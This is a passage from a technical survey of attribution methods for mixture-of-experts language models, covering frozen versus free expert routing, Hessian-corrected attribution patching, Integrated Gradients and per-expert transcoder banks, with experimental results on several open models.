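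An attribution graph made at 0.6 can't reliably show what the output would be if a feature were weaker, because expert 2 may run at the weaker value and the graph has no information about that expert. Comparing the input with a baseline raises the same difficulty. Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, adds up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the real one. Its attributions should sum to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. In the example, the output rises from 0 to 1.2 as the input goes from a baseline of 0 to 0.6. The derivatives contribute −0.5 up to the boundary and +0.2 after it, for a total of −0.3, which has the wrong sign.

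Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found this failure in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model. When the routers chose again at every step, a large and erratic part of the output change was left unexplained. Replaying the original selection removed most but not all of that gap. An incomplete sum can still rank inputs usefully. When Nguyen perturbed tokens in order of attribution, the ranking beat random orders for 91% of the outputs tested.

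Pruning has the same problem, though less obviously. It ranks nodes by their share of the frozen edges, and a feature whose only role was to put expert 1 ahead of expert 2 has no such edges, so pruning drops it even if removing it from the original model would have changed the answer. The full graph exactly accounts for what the selected experts added, but a pruned graph can mislead readers about which earlier features the answer depended on.

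### Three ways to put the layer into a graph

Researchers can train one transcoder on the whole layer, freeze the routing and attribute through the experts, or add the router's scores to the graph as nodes. The table shows each method applied to the example. The graph is made at $x = 0.6$, and the input then moves to 0.4, where the true output is −0.4.

| Treatment | Graph at $x=0.6$ | Output predicted at $x=0.4$ | What the graph hides |
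|---|---|---|---|
| One transcoder for the whole layer (ideal case) | Two features add −0.6 and 1.8 | −0.4 | Which expert ran |
| Frozen routing | Expert 1 adds 1.2 | 0.8 | Why expert 1 ran, and that expert 2 could have |
| Router scores as nodes | Expert 1 adds 1.2 and leads by 0.2 | A switch, but no value | What expert 2 would have output |

A single transcoder for the whole layer requires no change to the original method. It learns to predict $y$ from $x$, and routing is part of the function it approximates. Researchers already do this. The circuit-tracer package of Hanna and colleagues lists a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b, whose router picks 4 of 32 experts in each layer, according to NVIDIA's *gpt oss*.

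In the example, two JumpReLU features reproduce the layer exactly for any positive input. One is active whenever $x$ exceeds 0 and contributes $-x$. The other is active only above 0.5 and contributes $3x$. They can match the layer's jump because JumpReLU is itself discontinuous. A transcoder with ordinary ReLU features, like that of Dunefsky and colleagues, is continuous and could only approximate the jump with a steep slope. Even the exact version would be easy to misread, because neither feature corresponds to an expert. Someone inspecting the second might label it "large input" without realising that its threshold is where one expert overtakes another.

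A full-size layer is much harder for a transcoder to copy, because each feature has one threshold on one direction, while expert selection depends on hundreds of comparisons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives a rough idea of how much a real transcoder recovers, using one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with 131,584 neurons across its experts. After standard training, only 25.6% of those neurons had a closely matching transcoder feature. Starting from the neurons' own weights raised the share to 44.0%. The transcoder either missed what the other neurons compute or spread it across features that match no single neuron. A dictionary trained on the experts' combined output also gets no information about which experts produced it, so Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, propose giving each expert its own dictionary.

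Frozen routing keeps the experts visible. Researchers record the selected experts and their gate weights $\bar r_j$ and hold both constant, so the layer becomes

$$y = \sum_{j\in J}\bar r_j\,E_j(x)$$

Only the activation functions inside the experts remain nonlinear. A transcoder for each expert can replace them, or the experts' neurons can serve as nodes. Because every node then belongs to a known expert, researchers can add up how much each expert contributed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* does this with neuron graphs of Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 23 short prompts. In most layers, the routed experts together accounted for less than half of the influence, and the shared expert accounted for the rest. The paper suggests that the routed experts may matter less in some layers, or that the result may come from how attribution graphs are built. If a graph omits effects that pass through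 the router, researchers cannot use it to tell which explanation is right.

Those effects can be large. In the earlier example, the feature that raised one expert's score moved the output from 1 to 2.39, yet it would have no edge in a frozen graph because it changed only the gate weights. A researcher could include the derivative of the gate weights in the edges to capture small effects of this kind, but the edges would then no longer sum exactly to the layer's output.

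Adding router scores as nodes separates the two kinds of effect. A router score has the same form as a feature's pre-activation, so with the normalisation denominator frozen it also splits into one term for each earlier component. Li and colleagues use this split to divide scores among token embeddings, attention outputs and earlier expert layers. The margin between two experts' scores is usually more informative than either score, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the selection nor the gate weights. In the example, expert 1's margin over expert 2 is $2x-1$. At $x = 0.6$, the input contributes 1.2 and the constant contributes −1, so the margin is 0.2.

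Gemma 4 26B-A4B computes 3,840 routing scores for every token, 128 in each of 30 layers, and Kimi K3 computes about 82,000. A readable graph could keep only a few of them, most naturally those near the cut-off for selecting experts.

The edges into a score node are exact, but the node's effect on the rest of the graph is harder to draw. The margin of 0.2 shows that the router is close to switching experts, but the effect of the switch depends on an expert that never ran. Xu and colleagues therefore also compute the outputs of candidate experts that the router did not select.

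Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, found a related limit in models they built, whose routers share a small running memory that the experts cannot read. They could split the memory's contribution to any later routing margin exactly among the layers that wrote to it. But scores that accounted for the model's sensitivity to each change predicted the effects of interventions better than the exact split did, and Javat and Kazakov describe their record as "not a complete causal explanation of routing".

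### Is frozen routing like frozen attention?

Circuit tracing already freezes attention patterns, and freezing the router seems similar. In both cases, the graph shows what information moved but not why. In an acronym prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found that the word "National" had little influence on the output. They suspect that its main role was to shape attention patterns, an effect the graph omits. Freezing the router would likewise leave out any feature that matters only because it affects routing.

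Gate weights resemble attention weights because both come from a softmax, but the resemblance does not extend to expert selection. If both experts in the example run, weighted by a softmax over their two scores, the output falls by 0.25, from 0.39 at $x = 0.6$ to 0.14 at $x = 0.4$. Freezing the weights at their original values predicts a fall of 0.13, about half the actual fall. Because the output has no jump, derivatives taken at enough points along the path recover the whole 0.25.

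For very small changes, the comparison reverses. If $x$ moves from 0.6 to 0.59, expert 1 keeps running under top-1 selection, and frozen routing predicts the output's fall of 0.02 exactly. With softmax weights, the output falls by about 0.015, but freezing the weights predicts a fall of only 0.0065. Freezing softmax weights causes an error that grows gradually as soon as $x$ changes, while freezing a selection causes no error until $x$ reaches a boundary, where the error jumps. Attention variants that pick a limited set of positions before the head computes its weights should behave like routing in this respect.

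How soon the jump arrives depends on the distance to the nearest boundary. For any selected expert $i$ and unselected expert $j$, the smallest change in $x$ that would swap them has length

$$\frac{s_i - s_j}{\|g_i-g_j\|}$$

In the example this is $0.2/2 = 0.1$. Circuit-tracing interventions, with their typical factors of −4 or 10, are likely to cross boundaries.

Anyone who tests an attribution graph of a mixture-of-experts model must decide whether the layers after the intervention keep the experts they originally selected (fixed routing) or select again (free routing). Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, and the closest equivalent for experts is fixed routing. However, they let feed-forward layers beyond the edited range respond to the change, and in a mixture-of-experts model those layers would reroute unless the researcher prevented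 it.

A frozen graph is built on the assumption that routing stays fixed, so agreement under fixed routing is weak evidence that the graph predicts the model's normal behavior. Fixing the routing can also make experts process inputs that the router would never have sent them. Free routing tests the model as it normally runs, but a disagreement with the graph could come from a wrong edge or an expert switch, and the test alone does not show which. The choice between fixed and free routing will often matter. When Xu and colleagues replaced experts in two or three layers at once, the expert selection changed in at least one other layer in 91.5% of cases in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 83.5% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B.

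## How large is the error when expert switches are ignored?

Expert switches are common after an intervention, but a switch between two experts with similar outputs has little effect. Xu and colleagues measured how much switches change a model's answers, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They predicted the effects of interventions from derivatives and compared the predictions with runs of the edited models, once with routing free to change and once with it fixed. The predictions were almost exact with fixed routing but poor with free routing.

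### Predicting an intervention from derivatives

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every internal value it tests. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates the effects of all these patches from three passes. Researchers run the model once on each of two prompts that differ in a key detail, then make one backward pass to get the derivative of an output score with respect to every internal value. The predicted effect of patching a value is its difference between the prompts multiplied by its derivative. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The approximation is decent for small pieces of the model, such as one head's output, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends it for finding candidates to check with real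 patching.

An edge in an attribution graph is a similar product, except that its derivative comes from the frozen model.

Attribution patching treats the score as a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for its curvature. If $\delta$ is the change in an internal value and $M$ is the score, their estimate of the effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

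where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Software can compute the product $H\delta$ with one extra backward pass and never needs the full matrix, so they call the method HVP, for Hessian-vector product. For a large change, they split $\delta$ into equal steps and repeat the calculation at the start of each. Xu and colleagues use versions with one, five and twenty steps, called HVP1, HVP5 and HVP20.

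Suppose the score is $t + t^2$ as $t$ runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full edit). The true change is 2. Attribution patching uses only the slope at the start and predicts 1, while HVP1 adds the curvature and predicts 2. If an expert switch halfway along adds a jump of 3, the true change becomes 5, but HVP1, HVP5 and HVP20 all still predict 2.

The correction can work very well on dense models. Zhang and Wang tested Llama-3.1-8B on sentences in which the model has to supply the right person's name. For the five most influential attention heads, the error was 19.8% with attribution patching, 8.4% with one HVP step and 3.5% with five. On factual recall in the same model, five steps reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%, so derivatives can be unreliable even without expert routing. The theory behind the correction also assumes that the score's second derivatives change gradually along the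 path, which is true of ordinary transformer components but not of an expert switch.

### Swapping experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4

Xu and colleagues used 158 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks of difficult academic questions: 56 from MMLU-Pro, 52 from SuperGPQA and 50 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They made every edit at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. In one, two or three layers, they replaced one of the eight selected experts with one of the 16 unselected experts that had the highest router scores. The expert they removed had the highest, fourth-highest or lowest score of the eight. The layers were 27, 31 and 35 in Qwen and 17, 21 and 25 in Gemma, counting from zero. Apart from the swaps, they kept the selected experts in these three layers fixed, but let the routers in all other layers choose again.

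The methods had to predict the change in the gap between the logits of the correct answer and its strongest competitor. For the derivative methods, the researchers moved gradually from the old expert's output to the new one's. The routers reselected experts at every sampled point, so HVP5 did not assume fixed routing. The table gives average errors over 13 edits per question, nine with a single swap and four with several.

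| Model and questions | Average size of the real effect | Error of attribution patching | Error of HVP5 | Error with the switch correction | Reduction from HVP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0676 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0557 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.6, HLE | 0.0768 | 0.0357 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 61.7% |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1478 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47.4% |
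| Gemma 4, SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0975 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43.0% |
| Gemma 4, HLE | 0.2757 | 0.1031 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22.4% |

HVP5's error is 43% to 51% of the average effect on Qwen and 24% to 38% on Gemma. Curvature helps more on Gemma. On Qwen, HVP5 is only slightly more accurate than attribution patching.

### Holding the later experts fixed

To find out whether expert switches caused these errors, Xu and colleagues tested 16 pairs and 16 triples of swaps on each of 24 of the questions. They ran every edited model twice. In the first run, the other layers chose their experts freely. In the second, those layers kept their original experts, but the gate weights and everything else could still change.

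Under free routing, HVP5 had an average error of 0.0553 on Qwen and 0.1215 on Gemma. Under fixed routing, the errors were 0.000249 and 0.001385, about 220 and 88 times smaller, and the error fell on every question. Smaller edit effects alone don't explain this drop, because the average effect under fixed routing was still 91.2% of its free-routing size on Qwen and 92.8% on Gemma.

Taking more derivative samples barely reduced the error under free routing. On eight combinations per question, Qwen's error was 0.05692 with five steps and 0.05691 with twenty, while Gemma's fell from 0.11515 to 0.11344. An error due to curvature should have shrunk much more. Together with the fixed-routing result, this is strong evidence that expert switches cause most of the error.

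The 91.2% and 92.8% compare average effect sizes, so they don't show whether fixed and free routing agree on individual edits. If an edit moves the gap by +0.1 under free routing and −0.1 under fixed routing, the sizes match but the directions are opposite. Xu and colleagues also measured the difference between the two runs for each edit. It averaged 0.0583 on Qwen, more than half the average free-routing effect of 0.1078. On Gemma it averaged 0.1233, compared with an average effect of 0.4007. A researcher who measured an edit with fixed routing and took the result as the model's normal behaviour would often be badly wrong about that edit.

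These differences are also close to HVP5's errors under free routing, 0.0553 and 0.1215. In practice, HVP5 was predicting what the model would have done if its later expert choices had stayed fixed. An attribution graph with frozen routing also misses the effects of expert switches, but the percentages do not apply to it directly because Xu and colleagues swapped whole experts at one token position and measured a single output. They did not test edges between transcoder features. Changing one feature could cause fewer expert switches than swapping an expert, or more if the researcher multiplies the feature by ten.

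Studies that fix routing can still answer the narrower question of what an intervention does when routing stays the same. For example, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) suppresses one expert's contribution without letting the router choose a replacement, and describes the results as fixed-routing quantities.

### Adding the switches back

Xu and colleagues then tried to predict the effect of the switches. They ran the unedited model once and recorded every router's scores and the outputs of its candidate experts, including those it did not select. They also computed derivatives that link each expert's output to later router scores and to the answer gap. They could then estimate an edit's effect layer by layer without running the edited model.

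Let $z_s$ be the original scores at router $s$, and $d_s$ the predicted change in them. The function $g_s$ turns scores into gate weights, with zeros for unselected experts, and $L_s$ is its derivative at the original scores. The calculation is

$$r_s = g_s(z_s+d_s) - g_s(z_s) - L_s d_s, \qquad d_t = \sum_{s<t} H_{ts}\,r_s, \qquad S = \sum_s R_s\,r_s$$

The remainder $r_s$ is the part of the change in gate weights that the derivative misses. The matrix $H_{ts}$ (not the Hessian above) converts $r_s$ into a change in the scores at a later router $t$, and $R_s$ converts it into a change in the answer gap. At the edited layers, $g_s$ uses the experts the researchers assigned.

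Suppose a router keeps one of two experts, with scores 1.0 and 0.9, and gives the winner a gate weight of 1. If an upstream edit raises the second score by 0.2, the gate weights change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The derivative $L_s$ is zero because small changes in the scores do not affect the weights, so the remainder is the whole change, (−1, +1). The calculation therefore removes the first expert's recorded output, adds the second's, and passes the difference on to later routers, which may also switch.

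The calculation runs twice, once with the later routers free to switch ($S_{free}$) and once with their choices fixed ($S_{fixed}$). The prediction is

$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_{HVP1} + S_{free} - S_{fixed}$$

Subtracting $S_{fixed}$ avoids double-counting smooth changes in the gate weights, which HVP1 already approximates. Nothing in the formula is fitted to measured interventions.

As the table above shows, the correction cut HVP5's error by 60% to 63% on Qwen and 22% to 47% on Gemma. The smallest gain, on Gemma's HLE questions, is also the least certain, at 0.0146 logits with a standard error of 0.0094. The correction reduced the error on 36 of those 50 questions. Its main weakness is that it uses the experts' outputs on the original input, although a large edit changes those outputs too.

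The better estimates also helped find the edits with the largest effects. For each of the 24 questions, Xu and colleagues used each method to pick five of the 32 combinations, then compared these with the five that had the largest measured effects. Random choice would find 15.6% of the top five on average. On Qwen, HVP5 found 63.3% and the corrected method found 79.2%. On Gemma, the figures were 78.3% and 83.3%. That gain of 5.0 percentage points has a standard error of 4.5, so it could be due to chance.

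The researchers also measured each swap by itself, with free routing, and added the results to predict the combinations. This found only 69.2% of the top five on Qwen and 76.7% on Gemma, less than the corrected method found without any such measurements. The expert switches that follow two swaps together need not be the sum of those that follow each one alone. This matters for any method that adds up separate effects, as attribution graphs do.

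The correction takes too long to replace direct testing. For the 32 combinations on one Qwen prompt, preparing the records took 67.3 seconds and the HVP1 estimates took another 44.3, while running all the edited models took 2.33 seconds. On Gemma, these steps took 68.9 and 10.7 seconds, against 2.10 for the direct runs. Reusing the records for more edits would not make the correction faster than direct testing, because the HVP1 step alone takes longer. The method is more useful as evidence about where the error comes from than as a way to search for important edits.

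Measuring only some effects exactly may take less compute. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes a method that tests a few well-chosen components and uses the errors it finds to correct the estimates for the rest. The method depends on errors being similar across prompts of the same task, which the paper illustrates with GPT-2, a dense model. Errors from expert switches may vary more across prompts, since a small change in a prompt can change which expert is selected.

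The main results use 32-bit arithmetic, and earlier measurements in a 16-bit format gave much smaller gains. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the 16-bit error fell from 0.1281 to 0.1199 on Qwen (about 6%) and from 0.1631 to 0.1396 on Gemma (about 14%). Rounding may itself cause some expert switches, because a tiny perturbation can change the selection when two experts' scores are nearly tied (*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026). Researchers who run these models in 16-bit are unlikely to see the larger improvements.

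### Integrated gradients on other expert models

Nguyen put numbers on the same problem for Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution to input $i$ as

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output, $x$ the real input and $x'$ the baseline. They use $F(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ to show why a single derivative is not enough. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero. Averaging the slope along the path gives 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 recovers the full change of 1. Their proof that the attributions always add up to the output change requires a continuous function, a condition that networks of ReLUs and pooling operations satisfy and top-k expert selection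 does not.

Nguyen ran OLMoE-1B-7B on 60 short factual questions, using a baseline in which every token embedding was zero, and measured the share of the change in the generated tokens' logits that the attributions left unexplained. When the routers selected experts again at each step, the median unexplained share was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The share can exceed 100% because a coarse sum can overshoot. When the routers kept the experts they had selected on the real input, the median was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Keeping the original experts gave a smaller unexplained share on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200.

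Trials on two other open models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, gave similar results. Freezing the selection changed the unexplained share substantially but did not bring it to a stable low level. All three models turn router scores into weights with a softmax. Nguyen reports that on some other designs the share falls almost to zero when the selection is frozen.

The remaining 17% on OLMoE is much larger than Xu and colleagues' fixed-routing errors, which were about 0.3% of the effect on both models. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Xu and colleagues swapped a few experts at one token position, while Nguyen moved every token's embedding from zero to its real value, a much bigger change. Integrated Gradients also uses only first derivatives, and the unexplained share was still falling at 200 steps. Nguyen also used 16-bit arithmetic.

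The unexplained share was a poor guide to the quality of the token rankings. Its rank correlation with how well a ranking predicted the effects of perturbing tokens was −0.26 when Nguyen deleted tokens in order of importance and −0.22 when Nguyen inserted them. These results are about input tokens, so they do not show whether a transcoder graph of the same model would rank its features well. They do suggest that researchers should test a graph's ranking by intervention even when its edges do not sum to the total.

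## Should a transcoder know which expert ran?

Researchers who want transcoder features in a graph of a mixture-of-experts model can train one transcoder on the whole layer, or they can give each expert a small transcoder of its own, called a bank, and run it only when the router selects that expert. With banks, the layer's output is roughly

$$y \approx \sum_{j\in J}\bar r_j\,T_j(x)$$

where $T_j$ is the bank for expert $j$, and $J$ and $\bar r_j$ are the selected experts and their recorded gate weights, as before. A feature's outgoing edges therefore include its expert's gate weight as a factor.

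In the earlier two-expert example, where the layer switches from $-x$ to $2x$ as $x$ passes 0.5, one feature per expert is enough if the model's own router still picks which expert's bank of features runs. Moving $x$ from 0.6 to 0.4 then gives the correct output, −0.4, and no feature has to learn the router's boundary. A graph drawn at 0.6 would still contain only expert 1's feature, but a researcher could rerun the replacement model at 0.4 and see it switch to the other bank.

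Separate banks also have drawbacks. Each one learns only from the tokens its expert processes. If Gemma 4 26B-A4B spread tokens evenly over its 128 experts, ten million training tokens would give each bank 625,000 examples. In Kimi K3, with 16 of 896 experts per token, each bank would get about 179,000. And if several experts respond to the same concept, each bank needs its own feature for it, so the graph may show several nodes where a whole-layer transcoder would show one.

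### A test on one layer of Gemma 4

Bistras and Johnson tested expert banks in October 2026 on block 15 of the 30 in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They gave each of the 128 routed experts a bank of 512 features, or 65,536 in total. The router opens eight banks per token, which leaves 4,096 features to choose from, and each open bank keeps its four strongest. At most 32 features are therefore active on a token. The bank for expert $i$ computes

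$$\hat y = D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}_4\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_i u + b_i)\big)$$

where $E_i$ and $D_i$ are its encoder and decoder, $b_i$ is a bias and $\mathrm{TopK}_4$ sets all but the four largest activations to zero.

This design was trained for two tasks. As an autoencoder, a bank reconstructs its expert's output from that same output ($u = y$). As a transcoder, it predicts the expert's output from the layer's input ($u = x$), which is the version an attribution graph needs. In both cases, the training loss is the squared error on each expert's output, weighted by the router, before the layer adds the outputs together. Training used ten million tokens of web text and three random seeds, and the test used a fixed set of 250,000 tokens.

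The three controls have the same limit of 32 active features and the same loss, but choose a bank by different rules. Two of them use the expert's rank among the eight selected, so one bank serves whichever expert scored highest, another serves the second highest, and so on. The third reshuffles the assignment of experts to banks for each text sequence.

| Design | Banks × features in each | Features considered per token | Explained variance, transcoder | Explained variance, autoencoder |
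|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank per expert | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.432 | 0.518 |
| One wide bank per rank | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.347 | 0.481 |
| One narrow bank per rank | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.371 | 0.458 |
| Shuffled banks | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.118 | 0.387 |

The wide rank banks have as many features and parameters as the expert banks, so size alone does not explain the expert banks' advantage. Nor does the smaller search, because the same number of features are searched per token in the narrow rank banks. The shuffled banks differ from the expert banks only in lacking a stable link between expert and bank. Their low scores show that dividing a dictionary into 128 parts does not help unless each part always serves the same expert.

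However, the shuffled transcoder's 0.118 overstates the value of that link. All eight open banks receive the same input $x$, and with the assignment shuffled, a bank has no information about which of the eight experts it should predict, so it can do no better than predict something like their average. The shuffled autoencoder avoids this problem because each bank reads the output it has to reconstruct, and it scores much higher.

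The comparison with the rank banks is fairer. The expert banks lead them by 0.060 to 0.085 as transcoders and by 0.038 to 0.061 as autoencoders. When Bistras and Johnson checked the dictionaries after two, five and ten million tokens, the worst of the three expert-bank seeds beat the best seed of every control each time. The wide rank banks may have been undertrained, since they predict worse than the narrow ones despite having sixteen times as many features. Bistras and Johnson say the wide banks might improve with longer training or their own settings.

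None of the four designs is a single transcoder for the whole layer. The experiment shows that expert identity helps a dictionary predict the experts' separate outputs, but not that eight banks would predict the sum of those outputs better than one large transcoder. Errors in the separate predictions could cancel or add up in the sum. If two experts write +3 and −3 along the same direction, their contributions cancel in the layer's output. A whole-layer transcoder can then ignore both, while the two experts' banks use features to predict each one. Training the banks on the combined output would allow a direct comparison with a whole-layer transcoder.

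### How much of the advantage is arithmetic?

The expert banks lead partly because the experts are small. Each routed expert in Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 704 hidden units, so its output is always a combination of 704 fixed directions, one per unit, in a space of 2,816 dimensions. If you know which expert ran, you know that its output lies in a particular subspace with at most a quarter of the dimensions.

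To see why this helps, suppose one expert can write only horizontally in a plane and another only vertically. A bank for the first expert needs only horizontal features, while a bank that serves both must hold features for both directions and select which to use on each token. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the lead comes from this effect. They also have not run the natural baseline of keeping the four largest neuron contributions from each expert, which takes no training.

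Bistras and Johnson also do not know whether a router trained for the purpose would do better than the model's own. Dictionaries with a learned router already exist for dense models. For example, Mudide and colleagues' Switch SAE (2025) sends each internal vector to one of many small autoencoders, which avoids scoring every feature in a large dictionary. Bistras and Johnson suggest training such a router over the same 128 banks, which would show whether the model's routing is a better guide than a learned one or only saves training a router. They also warn that dictionaries split this way can learn the same feature more than once, and they have not counted duplicates in their own.

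*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) adds routing to a dense feed-forward layer by replacing it with tens of thousands of small sublayers, a few of which run on each token. Each sublayer is a full linear map, and the paper reports that selecting whole sublayers preserves the model's accuracy better than selecting individual neurons. This supports the general idea of treating a sublayer as a unit, but Gemma's 128 experts are far coarser units.

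The Gemma results come from one layer of one model, with 32 active features and a short training run of 611 updates. Explained variance is the only measure. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people can interpret the features, how much worse the model predicts text when the banks replace the experts, or whether changing a feature has the effect a graph would predict. The best transcoder leaves about 57% of the variance unexplained, which would go to error terms in a graph. The shared expert would need its own transcoder.

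The banks did not save training time either. The expert transcoder scores a sixteenth as many features as the wide rank control but took 1.10 to 1.16 times as much computing time to train. The test is also not fully independent, because Bistras and Johnson consulted the evaluation text while developing an earlier version and reused the expert-bank runs from that work, whose results they already knew. They acknowledge that both choices could favour their design.

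### A whole-layer transcoder for Qwen3.5

Shabalin and Piotrowski, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), tried the other approach on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained transcoders that keep the 32 strongest features per token, and wanted to know how many features would be copies of the experts' own neurons.

Their reason was the size of the layer relative to a transcoder. The layer has 131,584 neurons, with 512 in each of its 256 routed experts and its shared expert. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, but a feature's activation is never negative, so a complete copy needs two features per neuron, or 263,168. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features. Even if it were trained perfectly, it would do little more than reproduce the neurons, so there would be little reason to train it.

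The real transcoders fell well short of that. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as a copy if its encoder and decoder had cosine similarities above 0.7 with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron. By this measure, 15.8% of features were copies after ordinary training and 30.7% when training started from the neurons' own weights. These shares are high compared with those in dense models, but most of the layer's neurons had no copy in either case.

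Firing rate partly explains which neurons the ordinary transcoder copied. It predicted whether a neuron had a copy with an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With neuron initialisation, the AUC was 0.63. In a layer with expert routing, a neuron can fire only when the router selects its expert, so neurons in rarely selected experts are likely to lack copies. Separate banks would at least reserve some features for each expert.

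Routing should also make the copies less accurate. A neuron's contribution to the layer's output depends on whether its expert runs and on that expert's gate weight, and a feature with a single threshold can't always represent both. The experiment doesn't show how much this matters because it had no matching dense layer for comparison.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have evidence that copying a layer is hard even without routing. They trained networks of the same type to imitate a dense feed-forward layer of Gemma 3 4B with 10,240 neurons. A network of equal width reproduced 72.6% of the neurons, one half as wide reproduced 28.2%, and one an eighth as wide reproduced 0.9%. The smallest network still left only 15.2% of the layer's variance unexplained, so a network can predict a layer's output quite well without computing it in the same way.

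They conclude that a transcoder is unlikely to have much advantage over an ordinary gated network trained to imitate the layer, unless it has vastly more features than the layer has neurons. That would take a lot of compute for the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 2.75 million routed neurons in a layer, so even two features per neuron would require 5.5 million features per layer. The same objection applies to the Gemma banks, since each has 512 features for an expert with 704 neurons.

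However, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the transcoder features that copy no neuron include many that represent interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents. These features varied between training runs and matched the layer's computation less closely, so they may be more useful for identifying what a layer represents than for tracing how it works.

### What has been released

Almost everything researchers can download for circuit tracing is for dense models. Version 0.5.0 of Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer package, from April 2026, lists transcoders for dense versions of Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Its only set for a mixture-of-experts model is the cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b, with 131,000 features per layer. This appears to be the only publicly released transcoder for an open mixture-of-experts model, and no published attribution graph or evaluation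 seems to use it. The transcoder presumably treats the experts in each layer as one network.

Software is no longer the main obstacle. According to Hanna and colleagues' release notes, circuit-tracer has been able to load any model since January 2026, although a new architecture takes some extra work and the user must supply transcoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. There appears to be no counterpart for Gemma 4 26B-A4B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses the experts' neurons, rather than transcoder features, as nodes in its graphs of mixture-of-experts models.

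Sparse autoencoders for expert models are easier to find than transcoders. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers dense and mixture-of-experts models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. According to Qwen's model card, the release for Qwen3-30B-A3B has a dictionary of about 128,000 features for the residual stream. The *gpt-oss-20b* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists residual-stream autoencoders that Andy Arditi released in September 2025. These autoencoders can show which concepts are present between layers but, like other sparse autoencoders, cannot replace a layer's computation in a graph.

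Training a cross-layer transcoder takes considerable resources even for a small dense model. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 features per layer for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and the activations for 300 million tokens took up about 20 terabytes before compression. Expert banks trained like those of Bistras and Johnson would need more storage per token, because each layer's training data would include eight expert outputs per input instead of one output.

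### Cross-layer decoders when the experts vary

Expert routing causes a further problem for cross-layer transcoders because they have many decoders. The PyPI page for *decode clt*, a training package, lists 12 encoders and 78 decoders for the 12-layer GPT-2 small, with one decoder for each pair of source and destination layers. A cross-layer transcoder for a 30-layer model such as Gemma 4 26B-A4B would have 465 decoders.

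A feature that reads at layer 5 contributes a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to layer 20's output. In a mixture-of-experts model, that output depends on which experts layer 20's router picks, and the router's choice depends on everything the layers in between have added. The feature can't read any of that, so its decoder has to learn an average over the experts that tend to run when the feature is active.

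Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 on a set of tokens. On 75% of them, layer 20 selects an expert that should add 4 in response to the feature, and on the rest it selects an expert that should add nothing. The single decoder value that minimizes average squared error is 3, which is 1 too low on most of the tokens and 3 too high on the others. Other features at layer 20 can correct the error, but they add nodes to the graph, and the cross-layer transcoder was used to make graphs shorter.

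The direct repair is to give the feature a separate decoder vector for every expert in every later layer, and to use only those of the experts that run:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell}\ \sum_{j\in J^{\ell}} r^{\ell}_j\,W_{dec}^{\ell'\to(\ell,j)}\,a^{\ell'}$$

In the example, the decoder vectors for the two experts would be 4 and 0, and both predictions would be exact. The difficulty is the number of parameters. With 65,536 features per layer, ordinary cross-layer decoders for Gemma 4 26B-A4B would have about 86 billion parameters. Separate decoders for each of the 128 routed experts and the shared expert would have about 11 trillion, roughly 440 times as many as the model. Computation would grow much less, because only nine experts run per layer and software like Draye and colleagues' can look up only the active features' decoder vectors. But all 11 trillion parameters would still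 have to be stored and trained.

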